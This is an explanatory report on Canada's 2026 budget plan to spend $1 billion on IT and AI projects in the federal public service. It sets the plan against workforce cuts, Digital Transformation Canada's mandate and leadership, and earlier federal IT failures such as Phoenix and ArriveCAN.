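# Canada's $1 billion plan for AI in the federal public service

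## What did Canada announce, and what is the federal public service?

Canada's federal government tabled its 2026 budget on 5 November 2026. The government set aside $1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund for large information technology projects in departments. It also confirmed that a new organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, will lead the adoption of AI across the public service, and repeated the previous year's target of making the federal public service about 10 per cent smaller than its peak by 2029.

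The two measures have different stated purposes. The fund is meant to "improve service delivery" and "help make the public service more productive", according to the budget wording quoted in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026). The smaller workforce is mainly meant to save money. In the Government of Canada's *Cover letter by Prime Minister and Finance Minister* (2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney and Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne mention it alongside a balanced operating budget next year and slower spending growth, which is to fall from over 8 per cent a year in the last decade to less than 2 per cent.

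The fund is small by federal standards. The whole budget proposes $142.1 billion in new spending, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives* (2026). The spending review behind most of the staff cuts aims to save $13 billion a year by 2028-29, according to the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 and the Public Service*. That annual saving is thirteen times what the fund is to spend over five years.

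### Who federal public servants are, and who employs them

Federal public servants work for the national government's departments and agencies. Teachers and most nurses are not among them, because the provinces run schools and hospitals. On 31 March 2026 there were 345,282 federal public servants, according to the Government of Canada's *Population of the federal public service by sex and executive level*, the official yearly count.

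The largest employer is the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and had 48,774 staff on that date. Employment and Social Development Canada, which delivers employment insurance and public pensions, had 35,540, and the civilian side of National Defence had 31,838. These figures come from CTV News' *Size of federal public service drops by 12,600 jobs* (2026), which also puts 146,149 federal workers, or 42 per cent of the total, in the Ottawa-Gatineau area. The rest work in tax centres, benefit offices, ports, laboratories and prisons across the country.

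The Government of Canada's *Population of the federal public service by department or agency* shows the range of organisations in the public service. In March 2025, the federal prison service employed 18,902 people and the border agency 17,234. The immigration department, which decides on visas, permanent residence and citizenship, had 11,148 employees. Statistics Canada had 7,274, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency 6,380 and the National Research Council, a federal research organisation, 4,688.

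The official count includes permanent staff (officially "indeterminate"), people on fixed-term contracts, casual workers, students and federal judges. It leaves out soldiers, members of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), employees of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, ministers' political staff and anyone on unpaid leave. In March 2024, about 83 per cent of those counted were permanent and 13 per cent were on fixed terms, according to the Government of Canada's *Demographic Snapshot of Canada's Public Service, 2024*.

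About 70 departments and agencies form the core public administration, which had 270,477 employees in March 2026. Their legal employer is the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The other 74,805 federal public servants work for "separate agencies", a legal category that includes the Canada Revenue Agency, Parks Canada and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency. Each separate agency is the legal employer of its own staff, and it sets their terms of employment and bargains with their unions, subject to the approval of the Treasury Board's president.

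The Government of Canada's *Workforce reductions in the federal public service* (2026), a running tally of the cuts, covers only the core public administration. It therefore omits the Canada Revenue Agency, which lost more staff than any other agency in each of the last two years. The tally also shows a total population of about 232,000, well short of 270,477, because the government adds an organisation only after that organisation has finished notifying its employees, and leaves out the smallest ones for privacy.

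The Treasury Board has its own department, the Treasury Board Secretariat, which does much more than handle pay and pensions. According to the Secretariat's red tape review, its tasks include studying public service productivity, directing how departments manage money and assets, and leading "digital government transformation". The ministers who act as employer to most of the people facing cuts are therefore also responsible for the management rules that departments follow when they adopt new technology.

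### How the workforce reached 367,772

Budget reductions shrank the public service from 282,980 people in March 2010 to 257,034 in March 2015, a fall of 9 per cent, which is close to the size of the cut now under way. It then grew slowly for two years. From 2018 to 2023 the count rose by between 4 and 6.4 per cent every year, growing fastest in the first year of the pandemic. It peaked at 367,772 in March 2024. CTV News' *Size of federal public service drops by 9,800 jobs* (2025) reported that the drop the following spring was the first in ten years.

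The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Population of the Federal Public Service* lists the number of federal public servants alongside Canada's population. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

| March | Federal public servants | Canada's population | Public servants per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 282,980 | 33.9 million | 8.3 |
| 2015 | 257,034 | 35.6 million | 7.2 |
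| 2020 | 300,450 | 38.0 million | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 367,772 | 41.0 million | 9.0 |

Between 2015 and 2024, the federal public service grew by 43 per cent, while Canada's population grew by 15 per cent. Employment and Social Development Canada grew from 21,707 people to 39,089 and the Canada Revenue Agency from 40,059 to 59,155, together accounting for a third of the added staff. The immigration department more than doubled in size. The prison service grew by only 8 per cent, more slowly than the population.

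A week before the 2025 budget, Champagne said that the civil service had to return to "a sustainable level" and suggested that this meant its pre-pandemic size, according to BNN Bloomberg's *PSAC warns federal budget could lead to 70,000 job cuts* (2025). In the budget speech, he argued that the public service had grown faster than the population, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government* (2025). The budget called for "a more sustainable public service size of roughly 330,000 by 2028-29", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government to cut another 28,000 public service jobs by 2029* (2025). That target is about 38,000 below the peak, and the government rounds this reduction to 40,000. It is still some 30,000 above the March 2020 count, so the cut is smaller than Champagne's earlier remark had implied.

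In a Commons debate in April 2026, the government's speaker said the public service "grew by over 40% in the last 10 years" and added, "It is not sustainable", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The workforce did grow by over 40 per cent in the nine years up to its peak. Over the ten years to March 2025, the latest count then available, it grew by 39 per cent, because it had already begun to shrink.

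How excessive the peak looks depends on the starting year and the measure. March 2015 was the low point after five years of cuts. If the ratio of public servants to residents had stayed at its 2015 level, Canada would have had about 296,000 public servants in 2024. At the 2010 ratio, it would have had about 342,000, which is more than the government's target. From 2010 to 2024, the workforce grew by 30.0 per cent, the economy by 31.3 per cent after inflation, and federal program spending by 34.5 per cent. From 2015, staff and program spending grew almost equally, by a little over 40 per cent each. So the workforce outgrew the population but not program spending. The peak will still look too high by either measure to people who think Ottawa took on too many programs, but anyone who wants to keep those programs has to explain how fewer people will run them.

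The Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), the largest federal union, objected in *Federal Budget* (2025) that the government was cutting despite "the needs of a growing and aging population", and accused it of replacing workers with AI. A year later, in *Budget 2026*, PSAC complained that the government promises a lot while it keeps cutting the workers who would deliver it. In *Federal cuts risk real impacts for Canadians* (2025), the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union of federal scientists and other professionals, pointed to the people who inspect food, deliver benefits, protect data and track wildfires. Its president, Sean O'Reilly, said, "Canadians expect efficiency, not erosion." David Macdonald of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, puts the cutbacks at $54 billion over four years and says in *Warnings from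 the front lines of federal cuts* (2026) that they reach most departments.

Population growth supports only part of the unions' argument. To keep pace with the number of residents since 2015, the government would have needed about 39,000 extra staff by 2024, but it added almost 111,000. The rest of the argument depends on ageing, new programs and the quality of service, which are harder to assess with a headcount.

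### Budgets, fiscal years and two units of measurement

A Canadian budget is a statement of what the government intends to do. The finance minister presents it in the House of Commons, usually after months of consultation. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance published its advice for this budget in September, in *Recommendations of the Standing Committee on Finance for the 2026 Budget* (2026). Presenting a budget does not by itself give departments any money. Parliament must pass one or more budget implementation bills where the plans require changes to the law, and it votes on most departmental spending separately, through spending requests called estimates and the appropriation bills that go with them.

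Putting a budget into effect takes time. The government tabled its previous budget on 4 November 2025 and needed Bill C-15 to implement parts of it. The Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates* (2026) records that Joël Lightbound, the minister for government transformation, was still before a Commons committee about the bill on 10 February 2026. The $1 billion was likewise a plan on budget day, and the government had yet to introduce the law it wants for Digital Transformation Canada.

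The federal fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March, which is why official documents write years in pairs. "By 2029" means by the end of 2028-29, on 31 March 2029. The Treasury Board Secretariat takes its yearly headcount on 31 March, so the "2023-24 peak" is the March 2024 count, and the March 2029 count will show whether the government has met its target. If the Secretariat follows its recent schedule, it should publish that count in May or June 2029.

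The target of 330,000 is a number of people, but much of the planning behind it uses full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent is the work of one full-time job for a year. Two clerks who each work half-time make one full-time equivalent, and a student who works full-time for four months makes a third of one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a script for ministers, uses both units when it states that the spending review is to remove 16,000 full-time equivalents and so bring the public service to roughly 330,000 people.

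Mixing headcounts with full-time equivalents can be misleading. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses federal finances for Parliament, counted 441,000 full-time equivalents in 2023-24, when the headcount was under 368,000. The first figure is higher mainly because it includes the armed forces and the RCMP. In 2024-25, the headcount fell by 9,800, but departments' plans showed an increase of about 4,000 full-time equivalents. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Full-Time Equivalents in the Federal Public Service* (2025) explains that the plans give figures for the whole year and can miss a decline during it.

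The term "attrition" also appears in nearly every official statement on the cuts. It means shrinking a workforce by not replacing people who retire or leave. In 2023-24, about 4 per cent of permanent federal employees left, or roughly 12,000 people, most of them to retire. Departures shrink the workforce only if departments hire fewer people than they lose, and in the same year the core public administration alone hired 21,338 new permanent staff. Attrition avoids layoffs, but it leaves gaps wherever people happen to leave, whether or not their work is still needed. The governing Liberals had promised in the 2025 election to rely on attrition alone. Budget 2025 went beyond attrition, as the Canadian Press reported in the Lethbridge Herald (2025) on budget day.

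### Main dates

- 4 November 2025: Champagne tables Budget 2025, with the target of 330,000 public servants by 2028-29 and plans for an Office of Digital Transformation to lead the use of AI in government.
- 1 to 10 December 2025: The first six organisations, among them Natural Resources Canada and the Department of Finance, notify staff whose jobs the spending review may affect.
- 31 March 2026: The yearly count shows 345,282 public servants, down by about 12,700 in a year.
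- 4 June 2026: The government publishes its national AI strategy.
- 3 September 2026: The government launches Digital Transformation Canada.
- 5 November 2026: Champagne tables Budget 2026, with the $1 billion fund, and the government says it is "on track" for the 10 per cent reduction.

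## What will the $1 billion pay for?

The fund will pay for information technology (IT) projects in federal departments, and some of that technology will almost certainly be AI. But in the budget passages that reporters have quoted, the government did not describe the fund as AI money and said little about which projects it plans to fund.

### The budget's wording and the AI label

The government promised to speed up "transformative" IT projects through the Government Transformation Fund, to improve services and make the public service more productive, Pringle reported for CTV News. It mentioned AI separately, when describing Digital Transformation Canada, which is to "lead the adoption of AI and other emerging technologies".

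Pringle still opened the story by describing the fund as $1 billion "to adopt artificial intelligence technology". Wilson (2026), in *Federal budget includes spending to advance AI in public service*, also for CTV, described it in nearly the same way that day. But Morrison (2026), in *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly*, a Canadian Press story from 30 November, says the money is for "IT projects". Blake (2026), in *Ottawa Taps Wealthsimple's Tech Chief to Fix Federal Digital Services*, and Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, also describe it as a fund for speeding up IT projects. None of these three writers mentions a share set aside for AI.

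The AI label has some basis. Osborne places the fund under Digital Transformation Canada, and AI is part of that organisation's job. When the Prime Minister's Office set out the organisation's priorities in September 2026, it gave AI as an example of technology that could help departments share systems and cut duplication. Another priority was to use federal purchasing to help Canadian digital and AI companies grow. A third was to give public servants more modern and secure tools. The office did not mention AI there, though an AI writing assistant would fit. Morrison reported that Patrick Pichette, the organisation's chief executive and a former chief financial officer of Google, told a Commons committee in November that it would look to digital tools and AI to simplify processes.

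How much of the fund goes to AI will depend on the projects. Lightbound, the government transformation minister, complains that federal websites have too many forms and passwords. He said on 30 November that Canada is the only G7 country without a single sign-in for all its government portals, and in 2024 the auditor general counted 90 ways to sign in. Replacing those 90 with one would be a large IT project that matches the fund's stated aims but needs no AI. Software that reads benefit applications and drafts decisions would clearly be an AI project. Many other projects would be hard to classify. If a department moves thirty years of records out of an obsolete database, partly so that AI tools can search them later, it could fairly call the work either AI or overdue maintenance.

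Another part of the same budget refers explicitly to AI. Osborne quotes a commitment to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of "sovereign AI compute", meaning data centres with the processors that AI needs. The government plans to support these data centres with financial tools such as backstops, which cover an investor's losses, and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy capacity in advance. None of the quoted passages uses comparable wording about the fund for departments.

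The plan can also be confused with a second federal fund, the $1 billion AI Compute Access Fund, which subsidises the purchase of computing power for AI. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the government will now cover 80 per cent of a recipient's costs if the recipient buys from a sovereign provider. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced that change on 26 November, three weeks after the budget. "Canada's $1 billion AI fund" could refer to either fund, but it describes the compute fund better.

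The $1 billion is best read as the most the Government Transformation Fund could spend on AI. It is a poor measure of total government spending on AI, because departments can also buy AI tools from their ordinary budgets.

### When the money starts and who chooses the projects

The five years begin in 2026-27, the current fiscal year, so they end on 31 March 2031, two years after the target date for the smaller workforce.

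An even split would give departments $200 million a year, or $600 million by March 2029, the deadline for the staff cuts. The real amount by then could well be smaller. The government tabled the budget seven months into the first fiscal year, and the bill that would give Digital Transformation Canada a legal basis had only been introduced by the end of November. If serious spending starts in April 2027 and then runs evenly, departments will have received $500 million by the deadline. So 40 per cent of the money would arrive after the deadline in the first case, and 50 per cent in the second. Large IT projects also take time to produce any benefit after departments pay for them. Spending more in the early years would deliver more of the money before the deadline, but the government would need to have projects ready.

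Osborne counts the fund as part of the budget's biggest new spending on digital systems. New money would let departments replace an old system without first cutting something else to pay for it. If they had to contribute part of the fund from their existing budgets, they would have to take money from other spending while most of them are also looking for savings of up to 15 per cent.

A week after the budget, Osborne wrote of the projects that "we have no further details as to what might be included". Blake's description of the fund on 3 December gave only its total, starting year and general purpose. Neither writer says who will pick the projects. Pichette will presumably have a large say, since the fund sits under Digital Transformation Canada, and has hinted at a criterion. Pichette told the committee that the organisation will "focus on services with a high volume of transactions" and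 design them around what users need.

The number of applications a program handles is a sensible first guide to where to spend the money. If a new system saves staff two minutes per application, a program with ten million applications a year saves about 333,000 hours, or the work of roughly 185 people at 1,800 hours each. A program with 50,000 applications saves less than one person's work, though its software may cost nearly as much to build. Funding by volume would therefore favour taxes, benefits and immigration over a research laboratory or a small regulator. But small organisations also face cuts, and they would have to look elsewhere for help.

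A project can also serve one of the fund's two aims, better service and savings, without doing much for the other. A single sign-in would spare the public a lot of irritation, but it might free up few employees beyond those who reset passwords and maintain the old portals. A new internal finance system might save a great deal of staff time without the public noticing. Both would qualify under the wording that Pringle quotes, so whoever approves the list will decide the balance between service and savings.

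### How large the fund is

$200 million a year is about $600 for each of 330,000 employees, or $50 a month. That could cover a modest software subscription for everyone. The full $1 billion could instead pay for big projects, such as ten averaging $100 million or fifty averaging $20 million. It could not pay for both on a large scale, and the government's talk of "transformative" projects suggests that it has big ones in mind.

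The yearly average is also about 1.5 per cent of the $13 billion in planned annual savings. Whether the fund could pay for itself depends on how much work the projects remove, but it seems too small to be the main source of those savings. The government set the savings target a year before it announced the fund, and departments began notifying staff about job cuts eleven months before the announcement.

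The table below compares the fund with other federal commitments. The five-year savings from the 2025 budget are from Department of Finance Canada, the sums for the electricity grid and forestry are from Osborne, and the total for new spending is from BNN Bloomberg. *Feds hire Wealthsimple CTO for executive role at Digital Transformation Canada* (McLauchlan, 2026) gives the figure for the investment in Cohere, a Toronto AI company. The percentages are rough because the amounts do not all cover the same number of years.

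| Federal commitment | Amount | The $1 billion fund as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| All new spending in Budget 2026 | $142.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Five-year savings from Budget 2025 | $60 billion | 1.7% |
| Upgrades to the electricity grid | $50 billion | 2% |
| Changes in the forestry sector | $6.5 billion | 15% |
| National AI strategy | $2.3 billion | 43% |
| Equity investment in Cohere | $1.6 billion | 63% |

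As the last row shows, Ottawa is putting more money into a single AI company, Cohere, than into five years of the Government Transformation Fund. The government gets shares in Cohere that it may one day sell, whereas an IT project is worthwhile only if it makes the government work better. Still, the comparison suggests that the fund is not the centrepiece of federal spending on AI.

The fund is large compared with the budget's other digital measures. It is more than five times the $176.3 million over five years that the government proposes for a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which would enforce the planned laws on privacy and online harms.

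### The fellowship programme

The government is also setting aside money for fellowships that bring outside specialists into the public service for short periods. Pringle puts the cost at $17.6 million over five years and says the programme will recruit technical experts, professionals and academics for priority projects. Osborne gives $21.8 million without stating a period. Neither explains the difference. Both treat this money as additional to the $1 billion, and either figure is about 2 per cent of that amount.

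This is a small programme. If each fellow costs $200,000 a year, $17.6 million would fund about 18 fellows for the five years, and $21.8 million would fund about 22. A group that size could help choose the projects, challenge suppliers' claims and lead a few teams, but it could not build the systems. Permanent staff and contractors will do most of that work.

The fellows will come in through the Build Canada Exchange, a scheme for temporary work assignments that the government announced in the 2025 budget. Digital Transformation Canada has already used it to hire Diederik van Liere, whom it named chief product and technology officer on 3 December. Van Liere had been chief technology officer of the financial company Wealthsimple. He will remain at the company but step back from day-to-day work there, according to McLauchlan.

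### Reactions to the fund

The most detailed response has come from Osborne, who works for the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that wants Canada to have more control over its digital infrastructure. Osborne calls the idea of transformative projects "promising." In Osborne's view, departments could use the money to develop their own systems with Canadian suppliers, as France did with a secure communication platform for its public servants. Or they could buy more services from foreign companies and leave Canada among the "perpetual renters" of other countries' technology.

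Pichette's public remarks point towards the first option. "We are very dependent on U.S. companies today", Pichette told the Commons committee, and called it "absolutely critical" for Canada to have a sovereign strategy. But the second option is often quicker, and a government losing staff every month has reason to want quick results. Renting also leaves a department with subscription fees to pay from its own budget after the fund ends in March 2031. A department that builds a system will have to pay for maintenance, but it can decide when to upgrade and whether to change suppliers.

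Osborne also argues that the government gives the digital economy far less attention than its importance warrants, and contrasts the fund with the billions for the grid and forestry. That argument is weaker, because power lines are expensive to build whatever their share of the economy, and the fund is for the government's own computer systems, a small part of the digital economy. The lack of named projects is a more serious problem, because without them nobody outside government can judge whether $1 billion is too little or too much.

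Lightbound made the government's case for the spending, arguing that Canada should stop relying on "outdated, fragmented systems" because they are inefficient and often expensive to run, Morrison reported. This is a reasonable argument for replacing some systems, but it doesn't explain why the fund should be $1 billion.

Opposition politicians focused on other parts of the budget. The leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party attacked the budget's large tax deductions, saying "Christmas came early for the billionaires". The Conservative finance critic said that none of the government's spending was "making a difference on the ground". That criticism would include the fund, but it was aimed at the government's overall record.

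For technology companies, the fund is mainly a potential source of contracts. *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026* (Kervin, 2026) lists federal IT spending and changes to a research tax incentive as the top items for executives. The technology news site BetaKit was warier about the budget in general. In *Can Carney execute on the 'entrepreneur budget'?*, its managing editor, Rieger (2026), argued that the real test would be how fast and how well the government carries out its plans. Rieger pointed to open banking, which lets customers share their financial data with other companies. The government announced in 2018 that it would study open banking, but it has since missed a series of launch dates and narrowed what it intends to deliver.

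The appointment of van Liere was better received. McLauchlan reported that reaction among Canadian technology workers and investors was mostly positive, and that some people immediately sent in requests, including one for round-the-clock access to the Canada Revenue Agency.

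## What is Digital Transformation Canada, and can it deliver large projects?

Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada on 3 September 2026, mostly with existing staff and systems. It takes over Shared Services Canada, which runs networks, data centres and email for departments, and the Canadian Digital Service, a small team that builds online tools. It also takes selected functions from the Treasury Board Secretariat and from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's purchasing department. Its ability to deliver large projects therefore depends heavily on what it inherits, and earlier federal attempts to centralise technology went badly.

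### Mandate, leadership and origins

*Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists three priorities: shared systems, better tools for public servants and support for Canadian technology companies. These can conflict, because the cheapest shared system may be a foreign product that most departments already use, while a contract with a young Canadian company may cost more and carry more risk.

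Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for Digital Transformation Canada, also oversees the public works and procurement department, which handles most large federal purchases. Pichette, the chief executive, worked at Google from 2008 to 2015, after working at Bell Canada, McKinsey and Sprint Canada. He is paid $1 a year and plans to give a government stipend to charity, according to The Canadian Press' *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026).

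Pichette's career has been in finance and management. More of the technical experience will come from Diederik van Liere, the new chief product and technology officer, who led more than 600 people at Wealthsimple and was earlier director of data science at Shopify (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa taps Wealthsimple's chief tech officer to streamline government services*, 2026). Both companies build their own software and release it quickly, whereas the federal government has to run pension rules from the 1960s on computer code of about the same age.

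The organisation began as the Office of Digital Transformation in the 2025 budget. In an answer recorded by the Senate of Canada, the government said the office would find technology that works, spread it across departments and get rid of "redundant and counterproductive procurement rules". That describes a small central team, but the organisation Carney launched ten months after the budget also has to keep the government's data centres running.

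The federal government has used a similar name before. Its *Roadmap for a more Digital Government* lists an earlier Digital Transformation Office, which worked on the content of the Canada.ca website, and dates the Canadian Digital Service to 2017. The roadmap also set out two aims that Pichette could adopt unchanged: approving projects based on a working product instead of written justifications, and having real consequences for projects in trouble.

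The two main bodies in the merger work very differently. *Ministerial Transition 2025* (Shared Services Canada, 2025) describes Shared Services Canada as one of the largest buyers of information technology in North America. A briefing for its minister (Shared Services Canada, 2025) lists cloud services, databases, shared applications and data centre hosting at four sites among the department's services. Shared Services Canada's first duty is to avoid outages. The Canadian Digital Service sends small teams of designers and programmers to help departments improve particular services. These teams learn by releasing early versions and changing them often.

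GovInsider's *What it takes for the new Digital Transformation Canada* argues that the new organisation needs both the reach of the larger body and the speed of the smaller one. That is a fair description, but the larger body could easily dominate the other. If designers need the same approvals to change a web form as engineers need to replace a network switch, the government will lose the speed it created the design team to provide.

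### The planned Act, and whether departments must use shared tools

The government promised a Digital Transformation Canada Act in the budget, as Pringle reported, and the bill was still before Parliament at the end of November. Members of Parliament approved the budget on 19 November, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberals’ 2026 budget passes in House of Commons* (2026), but that vote did not enact the bill.

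The organisation can start work without its own law. Stephen Harper's government created Shared Services Canada by cabinet order in August 2011, and Parliament passed the Shared Services Canada Act the following year. Until a new law is in force, the merged organisation has to rely on that Act and on powers that cabinet transfers from other departments. A new Act could put those powers in one place. It could also settle which services departments must take from the organisation and who decides whether a department can opt out.

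Cabinet orders currently require dozens of departments to get their email, data centres and networks from Shared Services Canada, but tools from the Canadian Digital Service, such as one for sending emails and text messages to the public, are voluntary. At the launch, Carney spoke of "shared solutions across government" but did not announce any requirement for departments to use them. A common AI assistant or a common system for managing benefit cases could be either mandatory or voluntary.

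If use is voluntary, each department can find a reason why its work is special and the duplication continues, but if it is compulsory, departments cannot leave when the service is poor. Wayne Smith, Canada's chief statistician, resigned in September 2016 because he believed that dependence on Shared Services Canada threatened Statistics Canada's independence. He complained about the quality of the service and also that an outside agency could delay or block the computing that the statisticians needed.

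A sensible compromise would be to require departments to use shared networks and security, where every exception adds cost or risk, and let them choose other tools on merit. Even then, departments would need published service standards and some remedy when the organisation misses them. Shared Services Canada started without such standards.

### Outside experts and conflicts of interest

Specialists who join through the fellowship programme are supposed to teach their skills to permanent staff, who should then get better at judging, buying and introducing new technology. In the long run, this teaching matters more than the fellows' own work. If a fellow leaves after a year and nobody else understands the system, the department has gained little more than it would have from an expensive contractor.

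People who move between technology companies and government also bring financial ties. Pichette was a partner at the Montreal venture capital firm Inovia Capital, where he led investments in Cohere, the travel company Hopper and Wealthsimple, according to Hemmadi (2026) in The Logic. Cohere is an obvious candidate for federal contracts, and Pichette had urged the government to make it a national champion. He also advised on the national AI strategy, according to BetaKit's *Feds appoint Patrick Pichette CEO of new digital transformation agency*.

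Members of a Commons committee pressed Pichette about these links on 19 November. He said he had sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until September 2026 and had since "cut all ties", The Canadian Press reported. He had also resigned from Inovia but was still a "passive shareholder". He was setting up a blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without consulting the owner, and said he was working closely with the federal ethics commissioner.

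The Conflict of Interest Act covers full-time cabinet appointees such as Pichette. They must give the commissioner a confidential list of their assets, stay out of decisions that could benefit them privately, and sell certain assets or put them in a blind trust within 120 days. Pichette was still within that deadline when he spoke to the committee. After leaving office, appointees must wait a year before working for an organisation with which they had significant official dealings.

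A blind trust works best for shares a trustee can sell quickly, because the owner soon no longer knows what it holds. It works less well for a stake in a venture capital firm, which is hard to sell, so Pichette will reasonably assume the trust still holds his. Staying out of decisions about companies in Inovia's portfolio is the stronger protection in his case, but the public can judge it only if the commissioner publishes the terms.

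Van Liere's link to Wealthsimple raises a similar question. The company sells tax-filing software that sends returns to the Canada Revenue Agency, so it has a commercial interest in how the agency's systems develop. Public servants and people on temporary assignments normally come under the Treasury Board's internal conflict rules, not the Act. They report their interests to the head of their organisation, who decides what they must do. If those rules apply here, Pichette, who led Inovia's investment in Wealthsimple, would decide what Van Liere must do. Nothing suggests that either man has acted improperly, but it would be better for someone outside the organisation to decide.

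Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for digital government, called the organisation Carney's "13th new bureaucracy" in a party statement and pointed out that Pichette had made the maximum donation to Carney's Liberal leadership campaign in early 2025. The donation is a fair reason to ask how the government chose him. Calling the organisation a new bureaucracy is less convincing, since most of it is an agency that a Conservative government created.

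### Shared Services Canada, 2011 to 2026

The case for Shared Services Canada in 2011 was much like today's case for its successor. Departments ran 485 data centres and 63 email systems, many of them old and insecure. The new agency was to take over this equipment from 43 departments, move everyone to one email system by March 2015, and cut the data centres to seven by 2020. The government expected this to save money, so its 2012 budget permanently reduced the agency's funding, with the reduction reaching $150 million a year by 2014-15.

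The email project missed its deadline. In *Information Technology Shared Services*, an audit released in early 2016, Auditor General Michael Ferguson found that the agency had made limited progress. It had not agreed with departments on the level of service they would get, so departments could not tell whether service had improved or declined. It also could not show how much it was saving, partly because its calculations left out what departments spent on the changeover.

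After taking these savings, the government committed $2.2 billion in new spending over six years to federal IT services and infrastructure in its 2018 budget, much of it through Shared Services Canada. The government would have needed some of that money anyway, because demand for computing and the threat from hackers grew. But it had deducted the savings from the agency's budget before the agency had closed most of the old systems, and the agency had to keep those systems running while building their replacements.

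Old technology is still widespread in the federal government. In *Modernizing Information Technology Systems* (2023), Auditor General Karen Hogan reported that about two-thirds of the government's roughly 7,500 software applications were in poor health, including 562 that were critical to Canadians' health, safety, security or economic well-being. Dividing the $1 billion fund equally among those 562 would provide about $1.8 million each, which might repair a small application but would not replace a large one.

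The agency has had some successes. It moved departments onto common email and video tools, and public servants could work from home in 2020 partly because it expanded network capacity quickly. Its record suggests that a central body can run standard equipment reasonably well once everyone uses it, but the agency lost years moving departments from many systems to one.

### The Phoenix pay system

Phoenix, the best-known federal IT failure, was also a centralisation project. In 2009 the government decided to replace its 40-year-old pay system and move pay staff from departments to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The whole initiative was to cost $310 million and save about $70 million a year. Departments eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser positions, and the new centre opened with about 550 employees.

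In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, estimated that building and introducing the Phoenix pay system would cost $274 million. The Treasury Board had approved $155 million for that part of the work. According to Ferguson's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the executives in charge did not ask for more money. They shortened the schedule, cancelled a pilot with one department, and removed or postponed functions, including one for processing retroactive pay. Phoenix went live in two waves in February and April 2016.

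Phoenix underpaid some employees, overpaid others and paid some nothing. By June 2017, more than 150,000 employees had unresolved pay problems, and outstanding errors exceeded $500 million. Ferguson called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. The government has since spent several billion dollars running and repairing the system and compensating staff, so it has never achieved the promised savings.

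The problems with the Phoenix pay system came from staffing as well as technology. Federal pay depends on tens of thousands of rules in dozens of collective agreements, and experienced pay advisers knew how to handle the exceptions. Many of them had left by the time Phoenix went live. If the government had kept them for another year or two, the system would still have been bad, but many more people could have corrected its mistakes by hand.

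Replacing Phoenix has been slow. The government began looking for a successor in 2018. A year later, the Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that buying and testing one, and training staff to use it, would cost $57 million. In June 2025 the government chose Dayforce's software under a contract worth about $350 million. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because the contract extends well beyond purchase and testing. This time the government plans to move departments in stages while Phoenix keeps running, which costs more but means it can fall back on Phoenix if something goes wrong.

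### Benefits delivery and ArriveCAN

Employment and Social Development Canada began an even larger project, Benefits Delivery Modernization, in 2017. It is meant to move Old Age Security, Employment Insurance and the Canada Pension Plan onto one modern platform. The oldest of the existing systems dates from the 1960s. Millions of people depend on these payments, and a failure would hurt many who have no other income.

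The first cost estimate was $1.75 billion. Hogan reported in *The Benefits Delivery Modernization Programme* (2023) that it had reached $2.5 billion by April 2022, an increase of 43 per cent, and it has kept rising since. Hogan also found that the department had decided to move the benefits off the old systems first and leave many service improvements for later. That is understandable when an old system might break down, but the public may wait years for the simpler applications that helped justify the project.

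The department started with Old Age Security, which has relatively simple rules, and finished moving it in 2025. Employment Insurance is harder, because a claim depends on a person's work history, reason for leaving a job and local unemployment rate. Even the 2022 estimate for this project, $2.5 billion, was two and a half times the size of the new fund. Digital Transformation Canada could not pay for another project like it from the fund, but could pay for several pieces of one.

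ArriveCAN, the app travellers used to submit health information at the border during the pandemic, was a much smaller project but damaged trust in federal contracting. In *ArriveCAN* (2024), Hogan estimated that the app had cost $59.5 million, but the border agency's records were too poor to establish the exact amount. She also found that GC Strategies, a two-person staffing company, had helped to develop the requirements for a contract it later won. In a 2025 audit, she found that 31 federal organisations had given the company 106 contracts and paid it $64.5 million, often without being able to show that the company had delivered the work.

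Those departments lacked people who could specify the work, estimate a fair price and check the result. One of the better arguments for Digital Transformation Canada is that a central organisation with good engineers could help with all three. But it could also do harm if departments stop checking the work themselves because it is involved.

### Is this attempt different?

The government's main argument is that one organisation will now combine equipment, software design and purchasing expertise, under one minister and an experienced executive. Lightbound promised at the launch to bring "the country's brightest technologists" to work with public servants. There is also new money for projects, whereas Shared Services Canada had to find savings almost from the start. These are real differences, though the new money is modest compared with the cost overruns on earlier projects.

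Supporters can also cite the United Kingdom as evidence that a central team can do good work while a government is cutting staff. David Cameron's government set up the Government Digital Service in 2011, during deep spending cuts that shrank the civil service by about a fifth in six years. The service replaced hundreds of government websites with one, GOV.UK, and published design standards that other countries copied, including Canada. Departments needed central approval for large technology purchases, so the service could stop bad contracts before anyone signed them.

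The same British team did much worse with a single sign-in, which Lightbound also wants. Its identity system, Verify, was supposed to have 25 million users by 2020. Only 3.6 million people had signed up by February 2019, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019), and fewer than half of the expected government services were using it. Many people could not prove their identity through it, and some large departments kept their own sign-in. Publishing on one website required much less of those departments than trusting a central system to decide who could open a tax or benefit account.

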